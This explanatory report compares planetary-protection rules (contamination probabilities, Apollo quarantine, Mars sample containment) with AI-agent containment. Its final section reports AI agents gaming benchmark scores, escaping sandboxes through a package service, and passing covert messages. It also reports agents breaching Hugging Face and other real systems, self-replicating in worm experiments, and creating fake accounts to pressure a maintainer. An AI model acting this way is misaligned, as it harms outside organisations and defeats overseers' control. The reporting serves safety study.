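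The test also detects organisms that use oxygen and grow at moderate temperatures, while Mars offers neither oxygen nor moderate temperatures. In 1967, Sagan and colleagues asked whether the likely contaminants included cold-loving organisms that live without oxygen, and whether anything that survived the heat treatment could cope with Martian cold.

The limits can also be too strict. They apply at launch, so teams get no credit for microbes that the Sun's ultraviolet light kills after landing. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) recommended looking at genetic tests that would identify the organisms on board. Knowing the species would give teams a better idea of what might grow on Mars, although someone would still have to estimate each one's chance of growing there.

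### The case against multiplying

Two National Academies committees criticised the formula itself, for different reasons. One, whose *Assessment of the 1978 Report* (1992) dealt with Mars, thought that estimating the potential for contamination was "difficult if not impossible", and gave an example to show how little the result meant. It combined the 1978 estimate for growth at the surface with plausible values for survival and release, and got a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion for each microbe on board. The growth estimate was a guess, and it was so small that a lander could carry 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 on every square centimetre, and still stay within the 1 in 1,000 ceiling, which made cleaning look almost pointless.

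The committee believed that the chance of Earth microbes growing on Mars was "essentially zero". But it kept Viking's cleanliness levels for landers because instruments had become sensitive enough to detect single cells, so even dead microbes could look like evidence of Martian life. The limits now serve to protect experiments from false alarms at least as much as to protect Mars from contamination.

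In 2012 a National Academies committee on the icy moons, whose task included improving the estimates that go into the formula, reported "no scientifically or logically defensible path" for doing so. It examined a calculation for Europa from 2000, which had divided microbes into four classes by their resistance to radiation, multiplied seven factors for each, and arrived at a probability of contamination of 3.8 in 100,000, under the limit of 1 in 10,000. The committee thought that only one of the seven factors, the chance of landing on a geologically active site, could be known to within several orders of magnitude. The result is at least as uncertain as the least certain factor, so if the number of microbes on board could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the result could be too.

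The committee also objected that the factors depend on each other, a problem that more careful measurement would not fix. Suppose 1 microbe in 1,000 can survive the radiation of the flight, and 1 in 1,000 can survive the radiation around Europa. Multiplying gives 1 in a million. But the microbes that survive the flight are the radiation-resistant ones, and most of them may survive Europa as well, so the true figure could be closer to 1 in 1,000. The Europa calculation had separate factors for these two stages, which together reduced the number of survivors by a factor of between a million and 100 billion.

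The formula also treats each microbe as having its own separate chance of landing somewhere it could reach the ocean, but all the microbes on a spacecraft land together. If the spacecraft comes down where surface ice is sinking towards the ocean, most of its surviving microbes could get there, while even a heavily contaminated spacecraft does no harm if it comes down somewhere inactive.

The committee instead proposed a decision tree of seven yes-or-no questions about whether the target is habitable, whether anything could carry microbes to a habitable place, and whether Earth organisms could survive the journey and adapt. A "yes" to any of the first six means that current data show a barrier to contamination, so the mission needs no rigorous precautions. If only the seventh answer is "yes", the team must moderately heat sealed components. If every answer is "no", the team must sterilise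 the spacecraft thoroughly or cancel the mission.

The worst fault of multiplication is that it can combine several weak reasons for optimism into one impressively small number. The tree avoids this by requiring at least one barrier to be convincing by itself. But one mistaken "yes" is enough to release a mission, and scientists still have to agree on how much evidence justifies a "yes". The uncertainty now lies in that judgement, which makes it easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

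### Two calculations for Icy Worlds

COSPAR kept probabilities in its 2026 rules for Icy Worlds but split the calculation into two stages. The first stage decides whether a mission can move to Category II. To qualify, the chance that any part of the spacecraft reaches a place above the −28°C limit within 1,000 years must be below 1 in 10,000. This stage does not take microbes into account.

If the team cannot show this, it moves to the second stage and estimates the chance of delivering a live organism to such a place. The limit is again 1 in 10,000. The estimate now depends on the number of microbes at launch and on their survival in flight, near the moon, on impact and during the movement below the surface. COSPAR asks for conservative estimates where a value is poorly known. The 1,000 years run from the start of the 21st century, so the period has a fixed end, unlike the rolling period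 for Mars.

The first stage partly answers the 2012 criticism because it relies on orbits, impacts and the movement of ice, and the committee had considered the landing site the most reliable part of the old calculation. The second stage brings back most of the factors the committee objected to. COSPAR doubts that anyone could pass the first stage for Europa or Enceladus, so the criticism still applies there.

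NASA's Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024, is an example of a more careful calculation. The *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) found that sterilisation alone would have to cut the number of microbes by a factor of ten trillion. Most electronics and optics could not withstand that much sterilisation. The project instead set out to show that the spacecraft was very unlikely to hit an icy moon and leave a fragment on a part of Europa's surface that would be renewed by the year 3000.

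According to DiNicola, even large reductions in microbes would have made little difference to Clipper's risk. His model calculates the chance that at least one organism survives, which behaves like 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is each organism's chance of survival and N is the number on board. If a billion microbes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, about a million survive. Removing 99.9 per cent of them before launch still leaves about 1,000 survivors, so contamination is nearly certain either way if the spacecraft comes down in the wrong place. Avoiding Europa therefore reduces the risk far more than extra cleaning. Unlike the simple formula, the model accounts for the fate that organisms on the same spacecraft share, but it still depends on uncertain estimates of how Europa's surface changes.

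### Arguing the case as a whole

COSPAR no longer prescribes a format for these calculations. Teams may use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument may include a probability, but the team must also state its assumptions and explain why the evidence supports them. COSPAR also recommends that anyone running a mission give the body that authorises it "a reasoned argument" that the mission meets the goals of planetary protection.

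In 2021, a National Academies committee suggested a related approach for Mars. It pointed out that the existing rules account for how likely contamination is but not how much damage it would do, and proposed rating each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales. An extremely clean lander on ground of little scientific interest, with no way below the surface, would score 1 on both. A crew that landed in a Special Region with no precautions would score 5 on both. The team would then reduce the worst risks by whatever means worked, such as choosing a different landing site or cleaning a drill after arrival. This is more flexible than a spore limit, but combining two rough scores is still a form of multiplication, and the scores come from expert judgement.

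JPL is reviving modelling for Mars by adapting its Europa methods, with Viking as the first test. One reason is that private companies, and eventually crewed missions, will need ways to comply that do not depend on swabbing everything before launch.

### The assumption about growth

These limits rest on COSPAR's assumption that Earth microbes are extremely unlikely to multiply on another world. The evidence for this is good for most of the Martian surface, which is cold, dry and exposed to ultraviolet light. Specialists at the workshop behind *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission* agreed almost unanimously that the 1978 growth estimates were either right or too high. The assumption is less certain for pockets that nobody has examined, where one microbe that managed to multiply could be enough to contaminate the planet. Sagan and colleagues calculated that a single microbe reproducing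 once a month, with nothing to limit it, would take less than a decade to produce a population comparable to that of Earth's soil.

For Icy Worlds, COSPAR relies mainly on microbes never reaching the warm places, and JPL assumes in its Europa models that the subsurface is habitable. Mars budgets depend much more on the low chance that microbes will grow. A budget for something that multiplies easily where it lands, as a self-copying AI agent might, could not rely on that low chance. In the Viking example, an average of 0.875 live spores escaped from the lander's materials after heat treatment. With the chance of growth at one in a million, the risk was negligible. If growth were certain, and each spore's survival independent of the others', the chance of contaminating Mars from that one source would have been about 58 per cent.

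## How are samples handled when nobody knows whether they are dangerous?

COSPAR's rules for risky samples rely on containment and set no limit on the probability of harm, because nobody can count any organisms in a Martian rock before it reaches Earth or say what they would do here. A contamination budget, by contrast, starts with a count of the microbes on a spacecraft.

### Restricted Earth return

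A Category V return is unrestricted if scientists agree that the target has no native life, and the team then has no special duties on the way home. All other samples come under restricted Earth return.

A sample-return team must first "break the chain of contact" with the target. COSPAR defines this as preventing any material from another habitable world from reaching Earth or the Moon unless it is sterilised or contained. The Moon is included so that people and cargo can keep moving freely between it and Earth. The rule covers any hardware that a single unsterilised particle might have touched, so sealing the sample tube is not enough, because dust can cling to the outside. Exposure to space may sterilise some of this hardware. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* reports that microbes on dust and on the outside of a spacecraft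 can die within a few Martian days in orbit. That helps only if Martian organisms are no hardier than those from Earth.

COSPAR then prohibits a destructive impact on arrival, since a crash could break the container open. On the ground, scientists must analyse the unsterilised sample promptly, inside strict containment and with the most sensitive techniques available. They may distribute part of it only after a programme of life detection and hazard testing, or after sterilising that part by a proven process. If they find something that replicates and does not come from Earth, the sample stays contained unless they can sterilise it.

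COSPAR also says that a team should abandon its sample if the containment system may have failed and sterilisation is impossible. The same applies if new evidence moves a mission from unrestricted to restricted return and the team cannot assure a safe landing. A spacecraft that has already collected the sample must not return to Earth or the Moon. This rule is useful only while the spacecraft can still turn away, so the team needs a way to check the seals before it commits to landing.

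### Six questions

Samples from Mars are always restricted. For small bodies and Icy Worlds, the team decides by answering six questions from a 1998 National Research Council report. Does the preponderance of scientific evidence indicate that:

1. there was never liquid water in or on the body?
2. there was never a source of energy that life could use?
3. there was never enough organic matter, or carbon dioxide or carbonates and the chemicals needed to convert them, to support life?
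4. the body has been hotter than about 160°C since its liquid water disappeared?
5. the body has received enough radiation to sterilise Earth life?
6. equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, for example in meteorites?

The team must contain the sample only if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain". One "yes" lifts the requirement.

A body that nobody has studied therefore gets six answers of "uncertain" and stays restricted, and a team that wants to avoid the expense of containment has to find evidence for a "yes". But a "yes" requires only a preponderance of evidence, which is well short of certainty. Suppose a body needs containment, and reviewers have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" is about 26 per cent. If the errors tend to occur together, the chance is lower, though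 never below 5 per cent.

Requiring more than one "yes" would be hard to justify for the first three questions. If a body never had water, for example, its radiation history hardly matters. A "yes" to the fifth question is less reliable because it is based on how much radiation kills Earth life.

In the sixth, Fairén and colleagues argue instead that Martian microbes, if there are any, may have been reaching Earth in meteorites for billions of years, so exposure to them may not be new. But a sealed tube could protect organisms that would die on a long journey inside a meteorite.

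### The Lunar Receiving Laboratory

NASA used this kind of quarantine for the Apollo 11, 12 and 14 Moon landings. The first plan, in February 1964, was for a single clean room about three metres square to keep the rocks from being contaminated on Earth. Biologists insisted on a barrier that would also protect Earth from the rocks, and by 1967 NASA had built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston.

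*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts how George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, defended the cost before Congress. He put the chance of bringing back something deadly at one in a hundred million, then at one in a billion at a later hearing. Nobody had data on lunar organisms to base either figure on.

Air pressure inside the laboratory was lower than outside, so a leak would draw air in rather than let it out. Staff filtered and incinerated the outgoing air and sterilised liquid waste. Technicians handled the rocks through gloves built into the walls of vacuum chambers. They looked for hazards by exposing germ-free mice, quail, fish, oysters, cockroaches and 33 varieties of plants to lunar material, and by trying to grow microbes from it in several kinds of culture.

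An inspection of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies. In a full simulation in March 1969, none of the laboratories inside it finished its work without at least one break in containment. One official suggested testing the building with Q fever, a disease that disables people for several days but does not usually kill them. Managers objected, and the building opened without a test on any live organism. Staff signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

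Outside supervision of NASA was weak. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination brought together the health, agriculture and wildlife authorities, which had legal powers to keep dangerous organisms out of the country. But under a 1967 agreement, they could take no action affecting the lunar programme unless the committee agreed unanimously. NASA was a member, so it could block any such action. NASA had to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, except where it judged the action necessary for a safe mission.

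### The open hatch

The committee wanted a ship to lift the capsule from the sea unopened, with the crew inside. The engineers worried about waves and heat, and NASA's history of planetary protection gives the figures. The ship's cranes could lift about 14.5 tonnes, but the load could reach 20 tonnes in swells of two and a half metres. A filter on the cabin's vents that stopped 99.9 per cent of bacteria would have cut the cooling airflow by about 83 per cent, and a fan strong enough to compensate would have added more than 200 kilograms. Wolf Vishniac, the National Academy of Sciences' representative on the committee, suggested that swimmers attach a filter and a powered fan from outside, but NASA thought this was too dangerous for them.

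Instead, the agency planned to clean the cabin air during the flight home. The filters on board caught 43 to 50 per cent of particles on each pass, and the air went through them 180 times a day. NASA calculated that virtually no dust would remain in the air after 63 hours. The committee accepted this plan in 1966, asked for a filter again in 1968, and accepted the plan again in the spring of 1969. Its chairman, David Sencer, protested that the plan "violates the concept of containment" but agreed to it.

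The calculation depended on dust staying airborne until a filter caught it. On Apollo 11, the dust clung to everything it touched, and the vacuum brush removed little of it. Apollo 12 returned with dust on every surface and more in the air.

After Apollo 11 splashed down, swimmers wiped iodine around the capsule's vents, and the astronauts put on isolation suits before climbing out. The suits probably leaked, because they had seawater inside when the men took them off. Buzz Aldrin, quoted in *Apollo 11 Moon Landing Had a Plan for Lunar Germs*, remembered a rescuer sponging him down and throwing the rag into the ocean.

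John Stonesifer, who ran the recovery systems, thought NASA accepted the open hatch because its staff did not believe contamination would happen. The danger to the astronauts, whom the staff knew, was familiar and real. Another astronaut, Gus Grissom, had nearly drowned when his capsule sank after an earlier flight. NASA's choice was weak because a small group accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else.

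### Could the quarantine have worked?

The laboratory's containment also failed. On 31 July 1969 a glove on a vacuum chamber burst, and air rushed in over most of the samples. Two technicians exposed to lunar material went into quarantine. Carter counts two breaches and six quarantined staff during the Apollo 11 work. Deccan Herald reports that the historian Dagomar Degroot found that 24 workers were exposed. During the Apollo 12 work, a cut glove sent another 11 people into isolation. NASA also planned to break quarantine in a serious medical emergency by rushing the patient to an ordinary hospital.

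Degroot's archival work also shows that scientists at a 1964 conference expected containment to fail eventually. They hoped it would slow a microbe's escape until someone developed a countermeasure. By that lower standard, the laboratory might have been worth having, because its leaks exposed only a few people, whom NASA could then isolate. The open hatch provided no such delay. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said "we would have been toast" if organisms able to reproduce in the sea had been on board.

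The historian Jordan Bimm called the quarantine "security theatre". Carter, who had worked in the laboratory, considered it "still debatable" whether the building could have contained a dangerous organism. Christopher Kraft, a NASA flight director, thought the whole exercise was stupid and blamed a few scientists for "crying wolf".

The committee was ready to drop crew quarantine after Apollo 12. The Space Science Board, the National Academy of Sciences' advisory group, wanted to keep it for the next landing because the crew would visit highlands unlike the plains sampled so far. NASA ended it in April 1971, after samples from three landings had shown no sign of life or harm. The tests alone were weak evidence about the whole Moon. One scientist noted that his results came from destroying two grams of lunar material. The case for stopping also relied on the Moon's surface having been hostile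 to life for billions of years.

### Samples from Mars

That second argument is weaker for Mars, which may once have supported life. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting rock samples of roughly 10 to 25 grams each in and around Jezero Crater, and NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) have been planning to bring them to Earth. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, consider living organisms unlikely on such a hostile surface but do not rule them out, and want the samples to go first to a high-containment laboratory. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, also support "assured containment" for any unsterilised Martian material.

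The building would have to contain the samples and also protect them from contamination, which calls for opposite air pressures. A laboratory for deadly viruses keeps its air pressure low so that nothing gets out, while a cleanroom keeps it high so that nothing gets in. According to Freethink's *How NASA is planning to prevent a Martian plague*, a NASA team toured both kinds of facility and found no existing model that combined them at the scale required.

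Scientists then have to decide what to test for. To guide that decision, a COSPAR working group produced the Sample Safety Assessment Framework in 2022. The group concluded that predicting what an organism will do in a new environment is practically impossible, even for species from Earth. It therefore asked only whether scientists can rule out Martian life in a sample, not whether the sample is harmful. If they cannot rule it out, the sample goes into a "hold and critical review". Kminek (2022) considers the framework suitable, with minor adjustments, for any Mars sample return mission, so its use need not depend on whether the NASA-ESA plan goes ahead.

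COSPAR's policy also includes a note, beneath the rule on hazard testing, that universal tests "might not be credible" until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the samples. They could design more realistic tests once they had a particular organism to study.

McDonnell and colleagues belonged to a team that NASA and ESA assembled to turn these ideas into a procedure. Their proposal, which the agencies were still considering in May 2026, has three steps:

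1. **Measure variation.** Scientists find out how much the material differs within and between tubes, which tells them how many small portions they must analyse.
2. **Compare with chemistry that needs no life.** Living things on Earth build large molecules from a small set of parts, while ordinary chemistry tends to leave a wider mixture. An unusual pattern could reveal unfamiliar organisms, provided that they are based on carbon and also favour certain parts.
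3. **Work out the source of any biological signal.** Scientists ask whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from Earth. The team does not regard fossils as hazardous. Signs of recent Martian life would put the sample on hold.

The Apollo scientists tried to grow microbes from lunar samples and watched animals for illness. The Mars team does not rely on growing microbes, because most microbes on Earth will not grow in a laboratory and nobody knows what a Martian one would need. The team concluded that no practical test or series of tests could completely rule out extraterrestrial microbes.

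The final decision is therefore statistical. The team proposes a Bayesian method, which starts with an estimate of how likely the sample is to contain life and revises it after each result. This uses less of the sample, but the conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. Suppose the tests would miss life one time in ten and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then reduce an initial chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and an initial chance of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. Two reviewers with different starting estimates could therefore accept the same measurements and the same safety threshold and still disagree about releasing the sample.

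Contamination from Earth could also cause false alarms. The samples probably contain very little organic carbon, so even a trace of contamination could look important. The team recommends reading the sequence of any large biological molecules directly and comparing it with known life on Earth. Scientists may have to treat a sequence with no match as hazardous, although Rummel and Conley warned that it could still come from Earth. To reduce the confusion, mission staff keep records and samples of the microbes and materials that were around the spacecraft before launch.

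A sample on hold could in principle leave containment after sterilisation. But COSPAR's note applies to sterilisation too, because scientists who don't know what kind of life is present may be unable to show convincingly that a treatment kills it. McDonnell and colleagues list protocols for releasing samples, including by sterilisation, among the work still to be done.

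## What have AI agents done on networks they could reach?

Planetary protection relies on estimates because nobody has observed an Earth microbe growing on Mars. The evidence about AI agents is more direct. Researchers have built test networks and told agents to spread through them, which measures what agents can do when conditions favour them. In 2026, agents taking part in security tests also reached computers belonging to outside organisations. Those incidents show how well the barriers around a real test hold and how long people can take to notice that one has failed.

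### Early tests of self-copying

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-copying into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping the copy running for a long time. Their benchmark, RepliBench, tests these abilities with 86 tasks. The five leading models they tried succeeded on many components but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

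At about the same time, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that some models could already start a separate working copy of themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* points out that neither group tested whether an agent could spread across a varied network by breaking into one machine after another.

### Palisade's vulnerable machines

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, tested whether agents could hack into computers and replicate themselves there in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. It set up computers running web applications with four kinds of security flaw. To succeed, an agent had to find the flaw, get into the machine, and start a model there along with a copy of its own instructions and surrounding program. A working copy could then attack the next machine in the same way.

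Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. A year earlier, leading models had succeeded in 6 per cent, according to The Decoder. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.4 copied its own weights, which stay on its developer's servers. The agents instead installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent therefore measures how much better agents have become at breaking into a machine and installing a model on it, not whether a closed model could escape with its own weights.

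The Qwen models did copy themselves, though less reliably. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. A later model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent. In one run, the smaller model spread from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful copy took about 50 minutes. Palisade warned that anyone trying to shut down such an agent would have to deal with several jurisdictions.

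The test conditions favored the agents. Palisade told them to replicate, though not which flaws to look for. Live in the Future, a small website, lists other advantages: the agents could run commands without a person's approval, the target machines had chips able to run a model, and the applications had flaws that a competent administrator would have patched. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an agent spreading of its own accord. If they are right, the more pressing danger is deliberate release, which planetary protection was not designed to prevent.

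### A worm in a mock company network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study led from the University of Toronto, describes a longer experiment on a larger network. The researchers built a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. They released one agent, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times. The agent ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip.

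On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 per cent) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (about 62 per cent). The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations in a typical run and seven at most.

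Individual attempts to break in succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Failures usually occurred because the model chose a sensible approach and then wrote faulty code. Copies of the worm on different machines made up for this by returning to the same target and trying something else. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, at least one of three would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. Real attempts were less independent, and on average ten machines had still not been compromised after a week. The number of copies grew at a roughly constant rate before levelling off, without the repeated doubling that makes some worms so fast.

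In the main runs, the worm copied the agent's program but not the model, which ran for every copy on a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm installed everything, including a working model, in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines counted as able to run the model, and copies on the others had to send their questions to a machine that could. The researchers argue that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop the worm, but this is true only if at least one machine able to run the model survives, because the remaining copies need a model to direct them.

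The researchers made spreading easier in other ways. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none of the machines ran antivirus software or any other active defence. They also supplied tools that handled much of the installation, and with these the worm started a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into. A real company network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and its staff might notice the intrusion.

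The worm was weaker than a criminal's version might be, because the researchers left out features that would hide it and used a model that was already behind the best available. They also tested three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When the agent was given the published descriptions of these flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A network could therefore be at risk within days of a flaw becoming public, before a careful administrator has had time to fix it.

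On several occasions after an attempt failed, the worm changed its own code without being told to, sometimes to get past security controls on the machine. The researchers could then no longer trust the worm's records of its own activity, so they inspected the machines directly. An inspector checking compliance with a containment standard would face the same problem if they relied on an agent's own logs.

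### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade and the Toronto team both used data-centre chips. Owners have reason to watch these chips closely, which limits where a self-copying agent could hide. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic investigated whether cheaper machines would be enough.

The researchers first tested whether a useful model could run on household electronics. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them, because no single box had enough memory. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.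 At that rate, a 500-token plan would take about 21 minutes to write.

In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a second small model running on nine types of unfamiliar device, and it succeeded on eight. An ordinary worm would struggle with this step because its author has to prepare for each type of device in advance.

Finally, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself across and start a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Notes that earlier copies left for later ones raised the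 smaller models' success rate at the installation step from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent.

According to 华尔街见闻, however, GLM-5.2 was installing a model with 8 billion parameters, not copies of itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models in that size range could not complete the process reliably. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue that the experiment did not demonstrate self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. For a population to keep growing on TV boxes, the copied model would have to be small enough to run on them and able to do what GLM-5.2 did. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Their estimate that the population would double every few days applies to this hypothetical agent, and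 nobody has measured that growth rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the ..." He noted that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Reuters also reported that the researchers had removed some security steps (*AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

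His criticism describes the test fairly, and Zhou and Freeman call their own evaluations simplified. It is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the danger, since the Palisade and Toronto experiments had already covered breaking in. But each stage succeeded in a different experiment with a different model, which does not show that one small model could complete all the stages in a row.

Even a successful population of this kind would have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman considered Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that had infected more than two million machines at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. According to figures in 华尔街见闻, the same number of devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output equal to only 40 high-end data-centre chips. The greater difficulty would be getting rid of the population. ABC News'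 *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reported that Anthropic advised making devices harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In those experiments, researchers told the agents to spread. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a difficult set of tasks, to measure how well several models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work alone.

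The sandboxes did have access to an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents misused it, first to leave messages for one another and later to reach outside networks. The Toronto team supplied packages to its machines from files downloaded in advance, so its worm had no live connection to exploit.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's summary of the company's own report.

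| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet for the first time |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees some of the messages and internet access, but the leaders of the later response do not learn how significant they are |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents puts the package service out of action |
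| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 9 July | An agent takes control of part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, and agents turn to OpenAI's internal networks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
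| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

In a conference talk reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff put the origins slightly earlier, on 7 May. By either date, agents had been communicating without permission for about ten weeks, and gaining internet access for nearly eight, before OpenAI understood what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that agents were breaking out of their test environments.

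Hugging Face stopped the intrusion two days after the agents entered its working systems and a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI discovered its role three days later. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

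OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies ways of controlling them. The two groups counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 70,000 messages between them. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, joining gradually as it went on. Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,600 of their actions.

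The agents were trying to get a high score and had no plan to escape or spread. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers without solving the problems. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because it might detect the cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

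Their behaviour also varied. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical in their written reasoning, and refused to join. One recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a deadline. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, so agents with the same weights could respond to the same situation in opposite ways. A few reassuring test runs would have been weak evidence of what a thousand agents would do together.

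Rebuilding the package service removed the agents' messages and blocked the route they had been using, much as sterilisation removes the microbes already on a spacecraft. But OpenAI restarted the tests with the same model and the same unsolved tasks, and new agents soon found other routes.

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In an evaluation designed after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT customers made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company also believes its current monitoring system, which checks the reasoning a model writes as it works, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack, so it benefits from hindsight.

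The known harm was limited given how much access the agents obtained. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, collected credentials and obtained some private data. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached a small set of code repositories and gained permission to change files. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, agents gained full control of a research cluster, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data or products. Forlini points out that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could have been much worse.

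### Anthropic's tests on a live connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Willison (2026), the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that the unauthorised access occurred in six of them.

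Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so no agent had to break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models attacked real systems while trying to complete exercises in which an agent breaks into a practice system.

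BTW Media describes the three cases. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same company and obtained credentials and data from its working systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and got into one application before stopping. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had accessed customer data or were pursuing goals of their own. No one noticed the incidents until the review, roughly three months after the earliest one in April.

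The people testing these models had said that nothing was real, which gives the models a possible but only partial excuse that OpenAI's agents lacked. If a model will attack whatever it finds once someone calls the environment a simulation, it is safe only when that person is right. Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

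### AISI's test with internet access

The third set of events took place outside the companies, in a July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 by AISI. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. No one was relying on isolation to keep the agent away from outside systems, so the events were closer to an agent working with permission than to an escape.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

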